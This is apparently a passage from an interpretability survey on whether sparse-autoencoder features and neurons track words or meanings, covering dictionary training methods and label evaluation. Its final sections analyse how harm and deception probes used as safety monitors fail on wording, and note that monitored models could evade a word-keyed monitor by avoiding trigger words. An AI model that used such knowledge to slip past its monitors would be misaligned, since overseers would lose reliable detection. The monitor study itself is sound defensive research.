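Translation changes nearly all the words while keeping the meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, with any English in brackets removed. In each language, this feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

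A feature could pass this test by responding to the bridge's name in each language, which would make it a detector for a long list of names. But the same feature is also active on images of the bridge, which a list of names could not predict. This happens even though *Scaling Monosemanticity* used an SAE trained only on text.

Tests of features for code instead keep the word the same and change its meaning. One feature is active on the function name "bar" if the code defines "bar" to add numbers, but not if it defines "bar" to multiply them. The same holds if "bar" calls another function that does the adding or multiplying.

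Another feature is active on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it is not tied to one programming language. It is also active on division by zero but inactive on spelling mistakes in English prose, so it is not a typo detector.

The researchers picked these features because they were interesting, so the examples show that such features exist but not how common they are. It was also easier to show that a feature's strong activations fit its label than to find out how often the feature fails to activate on text that fits the label. The first sentences in other languages were only a basic check for such failures.

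A feature can also stay active when a text is translated because some surface cues stay the same. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for features active in at least four of six languages just before a model gives its answer to a problem. The most consistent included features for the full stop or colon before the answer, for the start of a new step, and for "is" and its equivalents, such as German "ist" and Spanish "es". The answers were always numbers, which look much the same in every language. The feature for "is" generalises across different words, but it responds to a grammatical role rather than to the reasoning.

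Writing one language in two scripts changes the tokens but not the words. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) applies this idea to SAE features. It cites earlier work on Hindi and Urdu, which are closely related but use different scripts. In that work, models transferred what they had learned from one script to the other only imperfectly, because the vocabularies differ and the scripts don't map cleanly onto each other. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that script matters more than linguistic structure in what multilingual models encode. Activity in both French and Spanish, which share a script, is therefore weaker evidence that a feature represents meaning than activity that also extends to Russian and Korean.

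### Words with several senses

Ordinary ambiguous words let researchers change the meaning while keeping the token the same. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs, the word has the same sense, as with "space" in a jungle clearing and between someone's teeth. In the other half, the senses differ, as with outer space and the space between teeth. They put each sentence into a fixed prompt and recorded which SAE feature was most active on the word. Ideally, the top feature would differ within a pair only when the senses differ.

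The results for three publicly available SAEs are easiest to read as the share of pairs in which the top feature changed.

| SAE for | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6% | 38% |
| Pythia-70M | 28% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 26% | 30% |

In GPT-2 Small, the top feature clearly depends on the word's sense, but it stays the same for 62% of the pairs with different senses. In the other two models, the top feature changes almost as often when the sense stays the same as when it differs, and a gap of four percentage points could be due to chance in samples of this size. The token is the same throughout, so the features in these two models do depend on context, but their changes have little to do with the word's sense.

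This is why the share of different-sense pairs with different top features, which Minegishi and colleagues call specificity, is misleading by itself. An SAE that activated features at random would score nearly 100%. Specificity was higher for features of attention outputs than for those of the MLP or the residual stream. Minegishi and colleagues take this as evidence that attention helps distinguish senses, which is plausible because only attention can bring in information from earlier words. But the attention features also had lower F1 scores, and F1 is higher when the same sense keeps the same feature, so part of the difference in specificity may be due to instability. Specificity also rose from about the sixth of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers onward.

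Minegishi and colleagues trained SAEs with different dictionary sizes on layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. Accuracy over all pairs rose from 60% with 8 times as many features as dimensions to 67% with 64 times as many, then fell to 66% with 128 times as many. Guessing would give 50%.

A change in the top feature for a word does not necessarily reflect a change in the word's sense. Minegishi and colleagues projected the top features onto the vocabulary to see which tokens they promote. For "space", the promoted tokens fit the word's two senses, with "flight" and "gravity" for one and "occupied" and "vacated" for the other. But for "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top feature promotes "oons" and "park", which would complete "balloons" and "ballpark". That feature seems to predict how the word might continue, regardless of its meaning.

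The most active feature may represent the token, while weaker features represent the sense. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing all the active features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) similarly treats the whole set of active features as the unit of analysis. The overlap between two such sets reflects how similar people find two concepts, though less well than ordinary cosine similarity does. When the researchers changed the meaning of a text in controlled ways, the amount the set changed did not match how much the meaning changed as people see it, so looking at more features doesn't by itself solve the problem.

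## Training dictionaries to separate tokens from context

Many features in these experiments tracked particular words. Either the model's activations mostly represent words, or the way researchers train dictionaries favours such features. Researchers can test the second explanation by training the dictionary differently on the same language model.

### Why common tokens take up so many features

A standard SAE minimises its error averaged over positions, so each short sequence of tokens counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Fix a sequence length, and let $p_g$ be the share of positions that end in the sequence $g$ and $\varepsilon_g$ the mean squared error there. The reconstruction part of the loss is then

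$$\sum_g p_g\,\varepsilon_g$$

A new feature that lowers the error by $\delta$ on a share $p$ of positions lowers the loss by $p\delta$. If "the" fills 5% of positions, a feature that lowers the error there by 1 lowers the loss by 0.05. A feature for a kind of argument that appears at one position in 10,000 would have to lower the error there by 500 to lower the loss by the same amount.

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Thomas Dooms and Daniel Wilhelm call this a class imbalance. They counted short sequences in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and found that many were more than a million times as common as an arbitrary sequence of the same kind. The SAEs they examined reconstructed common tokens more accurately than rare ones, and with fewer active features.

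Frequency alone doesn't put every context feature at a disadvantage, since a feature for French text could be active at a tenth of all positions. But if an SAE allows 20 active features per position, it has to use one of them for "French" at every token of a French passage, even though the language stays the same throughout.

The loss also ignores word order. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that summing a separate sparsity penalty for each position amounts to assuming that the features at different positions are independent. Real activations are far from independent. When the vector at one position was projected onto the vectors at the 500 positions before it, the projection accounted for up to 80% of the variance. That figure doesn't measure context-dependence, however. If the same token occurred at one of those 500 positions, the projection would do well even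 if every vector depended only on its token.

### A vector for every token

Dooms and Wilhelm first examined RES-JB, a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 Small. They estimated that between 35% and 45% of its features represent common single tokens and almost 70% represent common token pairs. The two groups overlap, because a feature that responds to "bank" also responds to "the bank".

Dooms and Wilhelm ran each vocabulary token by itself after the start symbol. In layer 8, 76% of features were active on at least one isolated token. The isolated runs correctly predicted the top token for 39% of these features (30% of all features) and at least one activating token for 66% (50% of all features), so the result depends a good deal on how close a match one requires. They also labelled the first 21 features by hand and attributed 13 to a single token or a set of tokens, such as "Pier", "told", or the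 set "weeks", "months" and "years".

Their remedy is to give the decoder a lookup table $T$ with one learned vector per token. If $x_t$ is the current token and $z_t$ holds the feature activations at position $t$, the reconstruction of the activation vector $h_t$ becomes

$$\hat h_t=W_d\,z_t+b_d+T(x_t)$$

The encoder and the loss stay the same. $T(x_t)$ supplies the typical vector for the token without using any active features, so the dictionary gains little by learning that vector again.

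In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary SAEs with about 25% fewer active features. Fewer than 5% of their features responded strongly to any isolated token. The comparison slightly favors the tokenized SAEs because the table adds 50,257 vectors to a dictionary of 12,288 features, although only one of these vectors is used at each position.

Dooms and Wilhelm tested whether the table still helps in a larger model by training SAEs on three layers of Pythia-1.4B and replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions. Ordinary SAEs raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6% in layer 12, 8.1% in layer 16 and 15.5% in layer 20. With the table, the increases were 4.5%, 5.5% and 12.1%. The table made the increase 41% smaller in layer 12 but only 22% smaller in layer 20. The SAEs were trained on just 70 million tokens, so fully trained ones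 might give different figures.

They also rated the complexity and consistency of 20 features from each of five SAEs for GPT-2 Small, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. The complexity scale runs from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics), and the consistency scale from 1 (no clear pattern) to 5 (no exceptions).

| SAE | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB | 4.1 | 2.5 |
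| Standard | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Standard with table | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| TopK | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| TopK with table | 4.2 | 3.0 |

Each average covers only 20 features, so it is rough, as Dooms and Wilhelm acknowledge. Adding the table raised complexity in both designs. But RES-JB, which has no table, scored much closer to the tokenized SAEs than to the other two SAEs, so other details of training also matter.

Removing single tokens mostly leaves features that represent slightly longer patterns. Among the first 25 features of one tokenized SAE, Dooms and Wilhelm list only one with an overall theme, film storylines. Others respond to "shown that" and "found that", to the second piece of a word, or to a unit such as "feet" after a number. A table of token pairs might capture some of these patterns, and Dooms and Wilhelm suggest trying longer sequences.

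### High similarity and low variance

Dooms and Wilhelm justify the table by comparing the residual stream at the last token of 38,000 prompts with the vectors for isolated tokens. The cosine similarity was very high in every model and layer, and the prompt's own last token was often close to the best match. More than 20% of the time, that token or a near-identical one (with different capitals or spacing) was the best match in the whole vocabulary, even in Gemma 2B, which has about 256,000 tokens. This seems to contradict Ethayarajh's earlier finding that, after an adjustment for how similar all words are, a single static vector explains less than 5% of the variance in a word's representations.

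The main difference is that cosine similarity counts what all vectors have in common, while variance leaves it out. Suppose each vector is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one shared by all positions, with a squared length of 90, one for the token, with 2, and one for the context, with 8. The full vector has a squared length of 100, and the isolated-token vector, which lacks the context part, has 92. Their cosine similarity is

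$$\frac{92}{\sqrt{100\times 92}}\approx 0.96$$

The cosine similarity is $90/\sqrt{100\times92}\approx0.94$ with the isolated vector of a different token, whose token part is perpendicular to the first token's. The right token is still the better match, but it accounts for only $2/(2+8)=20\%$ of the variance because the shared part doesn't vary. An SAE's bias $b_d$ can supply the shared part at every position, so a high cosine similarity doesn't show how much a lookup table would add.

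This may not explain the whole gap. A direction with cosine similarity $c$ to a vector accounts for $c^2$ of the vector's squared length. Ethayarajh's unadjusted figure of about 30% for GPT-2 would therefore allow a typical similarity of at most about 0.55, which most people would not call very high. The studies used different texts, and variance calculations often subtract the mean first, which would remove much of what makes cosine similarity high. Applying both measures to the same activations would show which explanation is right.

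Finding the right token by its nearest match shows that the vector still identifies the token. The token part of the vector can be small, as long as the context rarely pushes the vector towards another token.

### Keeping features similar on neighbouring tokens

Besides using a lookup table to remove lexical information, one can reward features for representing something else. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) assume that the meaning of a text changes slowly from token to token, while grammar and word choice change quickly. They assign 20% of the features to a "high-level" group and 80% to a "low-level" group.

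The first part of the loss asks the high-level features to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the whole dictionary to reconstruct it fully. If $z_t^H$ holds the high-level activations and $W_H$ the matching columns of the decoder, this part is

$$\|h_t-W_Hz_t^H-b_d\|^2+\|h_t-W_dz_t-b_d\|^2$$

The low-level features therefore learn mostly what the others leave out. This nested arrangement comes from an earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE. The new part is a contrastive term. A training batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent positions from different texts, and for pair $i$ the term is

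$$-\log\frac{\exp s(z_{t}^{H,i},\,z_{t-1}^{H,i})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s(z_{t}^{H,i},\,z_{t-1}^{H,j})}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity. A second term swaps the roles of the two positions. The loss is low when the high-level activations at a position resemble those one token earlier in the same text more than those in other texts. Features that never changed would not help, because every similarity would then be equal and the fraction would be just $1/N$.

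Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features and an average of 20 active per token. For tokens in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they then trained probes on the features to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did clearly better than Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on subject and question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The same pattern held for Wikipedia and a collection of web text. Ratings of automatic explanations were about the same for all three designs, which fits other evidence that this kind of difference hardly affects such ratings.

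The separation is incomplete. Topic and passage are easier to read from the high-level group, but part of speech is about equally readable from both groups. The high-level group is also trained to fit the activation, and much of each activation relates to the current word.

Predicting the question a token came from is also very close to the training objective, which already rewards features that distinguish one text from another. Predicting subject labels is a more independent test. Bhalla and colleagues varied the training on Pythia-160M and measured how the performance of five-feature probes changed.

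| Change to the training | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token instead of the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Put 50% of features in the high-level group | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Put 10% in the high-level group | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Penalise differences between neighbours, without comparing texts | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

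Comparing more distant tokens makes the features much more useful for identifying the passage but no more useful for identifying its subject. Anything that distinguishes a passage from the others in the batch lowers this loss, including a recurring name or an unusual format. The comparison with other texts matters, since penalising change alone does worse on both subject and question (last row).

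Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their own Temporal SAEs on the same two models and reproduced Bhalla and colleagues' smoothness scores on only one. The score measures how abruptly a feature changes between tokens, so lower is smoother. On Gemma 2 2B, both teams found 0.10 for the high-level group and 0.15 for the low-level group. On Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 and 0.17, but Luo and colleagues found 0.18 and 0.11, which means the high-level group was less smooth even though it was trained for consistency. Luo and colleagues also measured how long the signal along a feature's direction lasts after the feature activates, and this didn't clearly separate the two groups.

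The assumption of smoothness may be wrong for many concepts. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) observe that conceptual features of ordinary SAEs often activate at scattered positions across a text. A feature for sarcasm might be active only at the few words where the sarcasm becomes clear. A loss that rewards similar activations on neighbouring tokens would discourage such a feature.

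### Encoding whole passages

Another approach is to give the SAE a whole span of text at once, instead of encouraging similar features at neighbouring positions. Der and colleagues average the residual stream of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over a complete conversation turn and train an ordinary SAE on the averages. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, do the same for spans of ordinary text, which they call chunks.

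Averaging activations over a passage shrinks the part that varies from token to token and keeps the part that the whole passage shares. Suppose an activation is the sum of a passage part, which is constant within a passage and has a variance of 2 between passages, and a token part, which depends on the current token and has a variance of 8. The passage part accounts for 20% of the variance at single positions. If the tokens in a passage were independent draws, averaging over 32 positions would reduce the token part's variance to $8/32=0.25$, and the passage part would account for $2/2.25$, or 89%, of the variance of the average.

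Wang and colleagues used layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base and trained every SAE on the same billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. Each dictionary has 65,536 features, of which 128 are active on average. They cut documents into adjacent chunks $A$ and $B$ of 32 to 512 tokens and ran the model on each separately, so no information could pass between them. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations and $\hat y(\mu)$ the SAE's output for the input $\mu$. They tried three objectives, each with a small extra term that revives unused features. Mean-Chunk reconstructs the average it receives:

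$$\|\hat y(\mu_A)-\mu_A\|^2$$

Cross-Chunk predicts the neighbouring chunk, in both directions:

$$\tfrac12\left(\|\hat y(\mu_A)-\mu_B\|^2+\|\hat y(\mu_B)-\mu_A\|^2\right)$$

Joint-Chunk does both with one dictionary, half of which also has to predict the neighbouring passage. Representing words and formatting that survive the averaging still helps Mean-Chunk, but it helps Cross-Chunk only if they help to predict the next or previous passage.

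To count high-level features, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary and gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten passages that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no rule about surface form could explain the pattern. The pass rate was 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, 34.8% for Mean-Chunk and 16.8% for the Temporal SAE. But four fifths of the Temporal SAE's features belong to the low-level group, so a random sample is a poor test of the rest.

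Part of the difference may come from the test. Wang and colleagues had a language model judge which features were high-level, and instructed it to class named entities as surface form. They also used complete passages of 128 tokens to describe and score features, and told the model writing the descriptions not to look for a trigger word. This suits features trained on passages better than features that respond at one position. But they applied the same standard to every dictionary, and about two thirds of Mean-Chunk's features still failed it.

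### Backtracking without the usual words

Wang and colleagues also tested for the problem Ma and colleagues had found with reasoning features. They had a language model write 500 passages for each of five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (revising an earlier choice after running into an obstacle). They used 400 of the passages to select one feature per kind of reasoning for each SAE, and set a threshold that at most 5% of unrelated documents would exceed.

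For each of the 100 remaining passages, the language model wrote two new ones. One kept the reasoning but dropped familiar cue words such as "wait", and the other kept cue words without the reasoning. On the cue-free passages, Mean-Chunk's feature detected backtracking 66% of the time, while the features from the ordinary and Temporal SAEs detected it less than 5% of the time.

The test was harder for the token-level SAEs than these figures suggest. The cue-free passages also had to avoid the specific words on which the token-level features had been active, and the passages without reasoning had to include such words. The test had no comparable restriction for Mean-Chunk, whose features have no single trigger word. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that useful examples of reasoning often lack a trigger word. The result shows that the chosen token-level features depended on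 their words, but other features in the same dictionaries might have done better.

The results are more modest on a summary score for all five kinds of reasoning. The score averages the detection rate on cue-free passages and the rejection rate on passages with only the cues, so a detector that never fires would score 50%. The ordinary SAE scored 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, moderately better than never firing. The Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate on the original passages, which kept their cue words.

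Cross-Chunk did best at matching a passage to another passage from the same document, among 749 candidates, when the two shared few words. It ranked the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE. Related words could still help with matching, for example if one passage mentions lava and the other ash.

### Does the training find context or add it?

A Temporal SAE encodes one position at a time, like an ordinary SAE, so any information its features carry about earlier text was already in the model's activations. The loss only affects which directions the SAE learns. When Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts, some features stayed active after the subject changed, which must also reflect something in the activations.

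Persistent SAEs do add a memory of their own. Each feature $j$ has a state that mixes its previous value with its new activation $a_{j,t}$:

$$s_{j,t}=\lambda_j\,s_{j,t-1}+(1-\lambda_j)\,a_{j,t}$$

The decoder uses the states, and training sets each $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999. Luo and colleagues call the 1% of features with the highest $\lambda_j$ "slow". On Pythia-160M, the states of slow features are very smooth, scoring 0.047, but their activations score 0.206, rougher than the 0.15 for ordinary SAE features. Luo and colleagues point out that the smoothness therefore comes from averaging over time. Slow features also activate disproportionately often on punctuation and conjunctions. Their states help predict a text's subject, but a running total of topic words would too.

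The method in *Priors in Time* adds an attention module that predicts part of each activation from earlier ones and treats the rest as new information. In Luo and colleagues' version, this module has about 1.07 billion parameters, more than six times as many as Pythia-160M. A module that large might find patterns in the text that the language model never uses.

Averaging over passages is meant to discard token detail. Der and colleagues' turn-averaged SAE reconstructed averages well, with a normalised error of 0.097, but its error on single positions was 1.799, worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero everywhere. Such a dictionary therefore leaves out much of what the next layer receives at each position.

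An average of activations can reflect a text's topic even when none of the activations depends on context. The passage averages used to find language neurons have the same problem. A text about volcanoes contains more "lava" and "ash" than a legal contract does, so an SAE could learn a volcano feature from its average even if each token always had the same vector. This could account for some of the rise from 17.2% to 34.8%. Training a chunk-level SAE on averaged input embeddings, which don't depend on context, would show how much. The backtracking result is harder to explain by word counts, though the cue-free passages may still have contained words for obstacles and changes of plan.

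Steering tests come closer to showing what the model can use. Bhalla and colleagues amplified 30 features in Gemma 2 2B and found that Temporal SAEs gave a better balance between changing the subject of the output and keeping it coherent. Strong steering with Matryoshka features often made the model repeat tokens. Mean-Chunk had the highest steering score in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Later layers evidently respond to these directions, but that doesn't show that the model relies on them when nobody intervenes. Steering also pushes in the same direction at every position, which suits features trained to stay active across a text. Removing a feature on ordinary text and measuring the damage, as researchers have done with language neurons, would better test whether the model relies on it.

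How lexical a model looks depends on the dictionary's training objective as well as its size, whatever the new features turn out to represent. The language model was the same in each comparison, so a dictionary full of lexical features does not prove that the model is lexical. A claim about the model itself needs evidence that doesn't depend on the choice of dictionary, such as how much of the variance in its activations is explained by token identity, or how much the activations change when the context is swapped.

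## How explanations in terms of words mislead

Most people who work with a unit know it only by its label. Labels can mislead in two opposite ways. Sometimes a unit that responds to a word is named after a concept, such as "deception" for a unit that is active on "secret". At other times, a unit that depends on context is named after the word it is most often active on. Claude nearly made this second mistake when it described a feature as one for "the" in materials science, although the feature promotes physics terms.

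Labeling a word detector with a concept makes people trust the unit too much. The harm is harder to notice when a unit that depends on context is labeled with a word, because someone searching thousands of labels for signs of a threat has no reason to look at a unit labeled "the word 'the'".

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) lists features related to deception, many with one-word labels such as "secret", "reveal" and "revealed". A feature labeled "secret" could respond to the concept of secrecy or only to the word, and the label doesn't show which.

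### How the usual procedure produces both errors

Researchers usually collect passages that activate a unit, have a language model write a label, and score the label on further passages. Either error can occur at any step.

The passages come from ordinary text, where a word and its concept mostly occur together, so the top passages for a detector for the word "furious" will mostly be about angry people. Top passages also show only the strongest activations. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top passages led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages sampled from the whole range of activations also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", so the spelling seems to matter at least as much as the concept. The label based on top passages scored 0.74 on detection, and the label based on the wider sample scored 0.93.

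Wider sampling can also cause the opposite error. For another feature, the top passages led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. The wider sample led to a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54, close to chance.

The labeling prompt that Paulo and colleagues use puts markers around the active tokens and calls them "special words". This helps when a feature detects particular words. But if a feature responds to the subject of a passage and happens to be active on "the", the markers highlight a word that doesn't indicate the subject.

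Scoring often misses both mistakes because the passages that don't activate the feature are sampled at random. Suppose a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't", and one passage in 1,000 contains "stop". About 90% of the time, a random sample of 100 inactive passages will not contain "stop", and the label "the word 'stop'" will score as well as the correct one. Passages that describe anger without the word "furious" are probably just as rare in a random sample. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't distinguish a token from a token in a particular context, and suggest looking for counterexamples among passages that activate similar features. Features of random networks also get similar scores, so a high average score is weak evidence that the labels are correct.

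### One neuron on four datasets

A neuron can get a completely different label depending on the text used to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), researchers ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences that most activated each neuron. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

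On average, annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. In the top sentences from a single dataset, both annotators saw a pattern for 80% of neurons and 82% of randomly chosen directions. They both saw one in only 14% of sets of ten randomly chosen sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences on similar subjects have similar vectors, so the ten that lie furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a subject. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so a different group of neighbours lies furthest along the same direction in each one. The annotators' eagerness to see patterns probably contributed too.

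Counting words also revealed some consistent directions. For 23% to 30% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation within one dataset. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the trends in one dataset were specific to it.

The "neurons" in this experiment are single coordinates of BERT's final layer, read at a special symbol that precedes every sentence. The current token was always the same, so the results concern how people read top examples rather than how much BERT represents individual words. Neo and colleagues argue that their next-token neurons in GPT-2 may avoid the problem, because these neurons consistently promote one token and the prompts that activated them came from at least two of the Pile's varied sources. They concede that the problem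 could still occur if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

The choice of text matters for learned features too. In a dictionary of about 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of features per layer were never active in 10 million tokens of one web collection, compared with 1% for text from the Pile.

### Explanations with the highest scores

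In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 with supposedly the best explanations, those that scored at least 0.8.

They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that each explanation covers, such as "Wednesday" for "days of the week". They also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and checked whether its explanation covered that text. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the strings its explanation covered (precision), and the explanation covered 50% of the strings that activated the neuron (recall). The mean F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when they paired explanations with random neurons. The explanations contain real information but are often wrong.

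Some explanations may be wrong because they name a word but omit the context a neuron depends on. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to the word "most" and words related to comparison. The neuron was active in a sentence ending "for most people" but not in one about "the most talented artist in the group". Perhaps it responds to "most" only when the word refers to a quantity, though two sentences are too few to establish this.

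How can an explanation score 0.8 and still be this inaccurate? The original score used ten passages per neuron, five with top activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong for half of what it covers, but a passage with "2001" has to be among the five random ones for the score to drop. If a fraction $p$ of passages contain "2001", the chance of this is

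$$1-(1-p)^5\approx 5p$$

At one passage in 1,000, the mistake would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

The test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero as active, so weak activations, which have little effect on a correlation, can lower recall considerably. Huang and colleagues also found almost no correlation (−0.1) between F1 and the original score, but all these neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, so the correlation could be higher over the full range.

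They then tested whether the neurons affect behaviour as their explanations imply. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, copying their activations from a run on the same prompt with 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, and intervened on larger and larger shares of the neurons, starting with those whose explanations best matched the concept. These neurons had more effect than randomly chosen ones for numbers, but about the same effect for the other concepts, so there was no evidence that they represented those concepts.

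Neurons chosen because they were active on the relevant tokens and inactive on others had far more effect than those chosen using GPT-4's descriptions. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by their activations produced 80% of the whole layer's effect. A simple record of which tokens activate a neuron was a better guide to its role than GPT-4's description, though the comparison somewhat favours the record because the record was based on activations on the test inputs.

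Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer. But this kind of test could miss a partial effect, such as the effect of the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large.

### Trying every token in the vocabulary

Testing every token avoids relying on a corpus to contain the right word. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that inserts each of 255,994 tokens into a short template and records how strongly a feature responds. The simplest template is the start symbol followed by the token. If that reveals nothing useful, the agent can add context and scan again.

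An agent tested individual tokens on a feature in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. No token activated the feature when placed directly after the start symbol, so a table of activations on isolated tokens would have contained only zeros. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness", "flawless", "manageable" and "reassurance". The feature may respond to a good point that the writer is about to set aside.

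Neuronpedia, a public database of features, had 45 stored examples for another feature in the same layer, and in most of them the feature was active on "the". The scan found 22 other tokens that activate the feature, none of them in the stored examples. They included "inthe", the Italian words "nella" and "nei", which mean "in the", and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. Someone who saw only the stored examples could easily have labelled this feature "the".

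A third feature, in layer 6, responded strongly to "endforeach", a keyword in the programming language PHP, in all six templates the agent tried. This token was also missing from the stored examples, though it may well occur in the corpus they came from.

Liu and colleagues score a label by how often sentences that fit it activate the feature and how often near misses leave the feature inactive. These scores show that a label is too narrow only if some of the near misses activate the feature. The label "Italian prepositional articles" scored 100% on both measures for the "in the" feature, even though most of the stored examples were English. Huang and colleagues' recall measure would have shown the problem, because it starts from text that activates the unit.

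Scanning complements stored examples but isn't better overall. On 100 features, labels that began with Neuronpedia's examples reached a combined score of 91.4% after revision, compared with 88.5% for labels that began with the scan. Scanning with short templates will also miss features that need a paragraph of context.

### A monitor that follows one word

A wrong label can affect a safety monitor. Suppose a company uses a feature labelled "deception" to screen 1,000 messages, 10 of which are deceptive. The feature is actually active on the word "honestly", which liars use more often than other people but many honest people also use.

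| | Deceptive | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 940 | 946 |

Precision is 4/54, or about 7%, and recall is 4/10, or 40%. The monitor classifies 94.4% of messages correctly, but one that never flagged anything would classify about 99% correctly.

The developers could easily have missed this. If they tested the feature on 100 deceptive and 100 innocent messages, it would flag about 40 of the deceptive ones and 5 of the innocent ones, for a precision of 89%. If they collected its top examples from the same balanced set, about nine in ten would be deceptive, and "deception" would seem the obvious label. Recall could also fall to zero if the people (or models) being monitored learned to avoid the word.

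Real monitors have had similar problems. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that detect harmful requests from a model's activations at the last token. These probes are units in the sense used here, although nobody has to guess their labels. They were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well, with accuracies of 84% to 100%.

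The researchers then had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts, accuracy on two of the datasets rose from 21–37% to 83–100%, so the phrasing had evidently triggered the probes. Single words also triggered them. The false positive rate was 40% to 80% on harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

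The models may still have a representation of harm. The harmful and harmless training prompts differed so much in wording that a probe could separate them by wording alone.

Deception probes can fail in the same way. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two existing probes for Llama 3.3 70B on honest answers that resemble lies. In one test, the model plays an actor who recites a student's false excuse about a grandmother's surgery. In another, it gives obviously sarcastic answers. Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the answers in these tests, but fewer than 36% when the model paraphrased or translated a lie someone else had written. The exact wording may explain part of that difference, but the instructions also changed. Gupta and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for other probes.

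Other probes do better than word counts. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict from activations which capabilities a request requires, then tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' accuracy fell from 94% to 60%, while a classifier based on individual words fell from 83% to 39%. The probes evidently relied partly on wording but also picked up information that the word counts missed.

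*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes two conversations in which the model answers a question after seeing a hint. Both end with the same follow-up question and the same answer, "Yes." That answer is true in one conversation and a lie in the other, and a deception probe scored them far apart. The difference must come from the earlier text, which a deception detector should take into account, though a single pair can't rule out a cue somewhere in that text.

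David and Fomin (2026) found in *Prompted to Discriminate* that their probe detected malicious messages from unfamiliar datasets better when the prompt included an instruction to classify the message. Calling the classes "A" and "B" helped about as much as calling them "malicious" and "benign", so the benefit didn't depend on alarming words in the instruction. They still don't claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself.

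### When a list of words is the right label

Labels can still name words. Many units in early layers respond to particular tokens, as the detectors in the OPT models do, and for them a label such as "the token 'weather'" is more accurate than "meteorology".

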